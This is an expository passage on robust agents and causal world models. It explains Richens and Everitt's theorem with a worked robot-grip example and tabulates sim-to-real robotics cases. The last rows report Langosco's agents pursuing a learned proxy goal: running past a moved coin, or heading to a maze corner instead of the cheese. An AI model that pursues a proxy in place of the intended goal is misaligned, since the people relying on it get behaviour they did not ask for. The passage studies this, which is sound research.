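If a policy does nearly as well as possible however friction changes, it must somehow contain information about what friction does. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a general version of this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They show that if an agent makes a single decision and keeps its regret low under a large set of interventions on its environment, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects its success from the agent's decisions alone.

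The proof uses the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a robot must choose a firm grip for heavy boxes or a gentle one for light boxes, and earns 1 for the right choice and 0 otherwise. Normally a box is heavy with probability p. An experimenter announces that, with probability q, a heavy box will replace the original one. The chance of a heavy box is now q + (1 − q)p, and the best choice switches to firm when this reaches one half. If the robot switches at q = 0.375, the experimenter can infer from its decisions alone that p must be 0.2.

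A slightly imperfect robot, whose regret may be as high as 0.02, can switch when the chance of a heavy box is anywhere between 0.49 and 0.51, so the estimate of p can be off by up to about 0.016. In general, when the regret is small, the error in the reconstructed model grows in proportion to it, and weak causal links may become impossible to detect.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. Every variable must have finitely many values, and the best decision must depend on the environment. The agent must cope with interventions on every variable and with random mixtures of them. The theorem assumes the agent knows which intervention has occurred, as the gripping robot does. Agents that have to find out face a harder task, so the result covers them too. The theorem holds for almost all environments, and the exceptions are finely balanced ones.

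The most important assumption for robots is that the decision does not affect the environment variables that determine success. Choosing a grip meets this assumption because the choice doesn't change the weight of the box. Pushing a block violates it because the push changes where the block is. The assumption therefore excludes ordinary robot control. Richens and Everitt mention Peng's randomized physics as an example of an intervention. Their theorem does not cover Peng's policy, but they expect it to extend to such tasks. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar result for goal-directed agents, and also proves that an agent that optimises only its immediate reward need not learn how its actions change the world.

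No robot in the earlier cases was robust to interventions on everything, so even an extended theorem would not imply that any of them had learned a full causal model. A policy that is robust to a narrower set of changes may need only part of a causal model. The memory of OpenAI's cube policy contained more information about size than about mass, which is consistent with that.

The theorem also assumes an agent that already does well by the true measure of success, and doesn't show how to train one. An agent that ignores a moved coin has high regret in that environment, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, however well it handles new scenery. Richens and Everitt themselves note that if the training data don't determine the causal model, an agent can't learn the model from them, whatever reward it receives.

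### The cases side by side

In this table, "measured" includes both measurements that engineers made beforehand and estimates that a policy made while acting.

| Case | What varied | Ignored, tolerated or measured | What stayed fixed | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating an object (Tobin) | Textures, lights, distractors, camera position | Ignored textures and lights; corrected for small camera shifts | Table height, each object's shape and size | Larger errors when another object partly hid the target |
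| Pushing a puck (Peng) | Mass, friction, damping, delays, sensor noise | Tolerated noise and changing delays; may have measured friction through memory | A rigid puck | Some pushes missed, apparently more often without memory |
| Turning a block (Dactyl) | Size, mass, friction, motor strength, delays, images | Tolerated noise; memory held information about size, with no proof that the policy used it | Rigid fingertips, no screw holes, no need to hold the block still at the target | Dropped blocks, edges caught in screw holes, poor results with a sphere |
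| Turning a Rubik's cube (OpenAI) | Similar properties over automatically widened ranges, plus interference from random networks | Adapted during simulated trials; evidence from the real hand is mixed | The basic structure of the simulated hand and cube | Most full scrambles, and all of them when cameras read the faces |
| Turning a screwdriver (Hsieh) | Mass, balance, friction, size, controller settings | Tolerated some variation; real recordings supplied the missing movement | A hinge in place of a screw thread | The simulation-trained policy never finished driving a screw |
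| Walking with measured motors (Hwangbo) | Body masses, centres of mass, joint positions | Tolerated changes in the body; engineers measured the motors | The motor model | Policies trained with poor motor models fell at once |
| Walking with adaptation (Kumar) | Load, friction, motor strength, ground height | Measured their combined effect from the last half second | No stairs or soft ground | Some attempts on outdoor stairs |
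| Collecting a coin (Langosco) | Layouts, scenery, obstacles | Coped with new layouts and scenery | Coin at the right-hand end | Ran past a moved coin |
| Finding cheese in a maze (Langosco) | Walls | Found its way through new mazes | Cheese in the top right corner | Went to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere |
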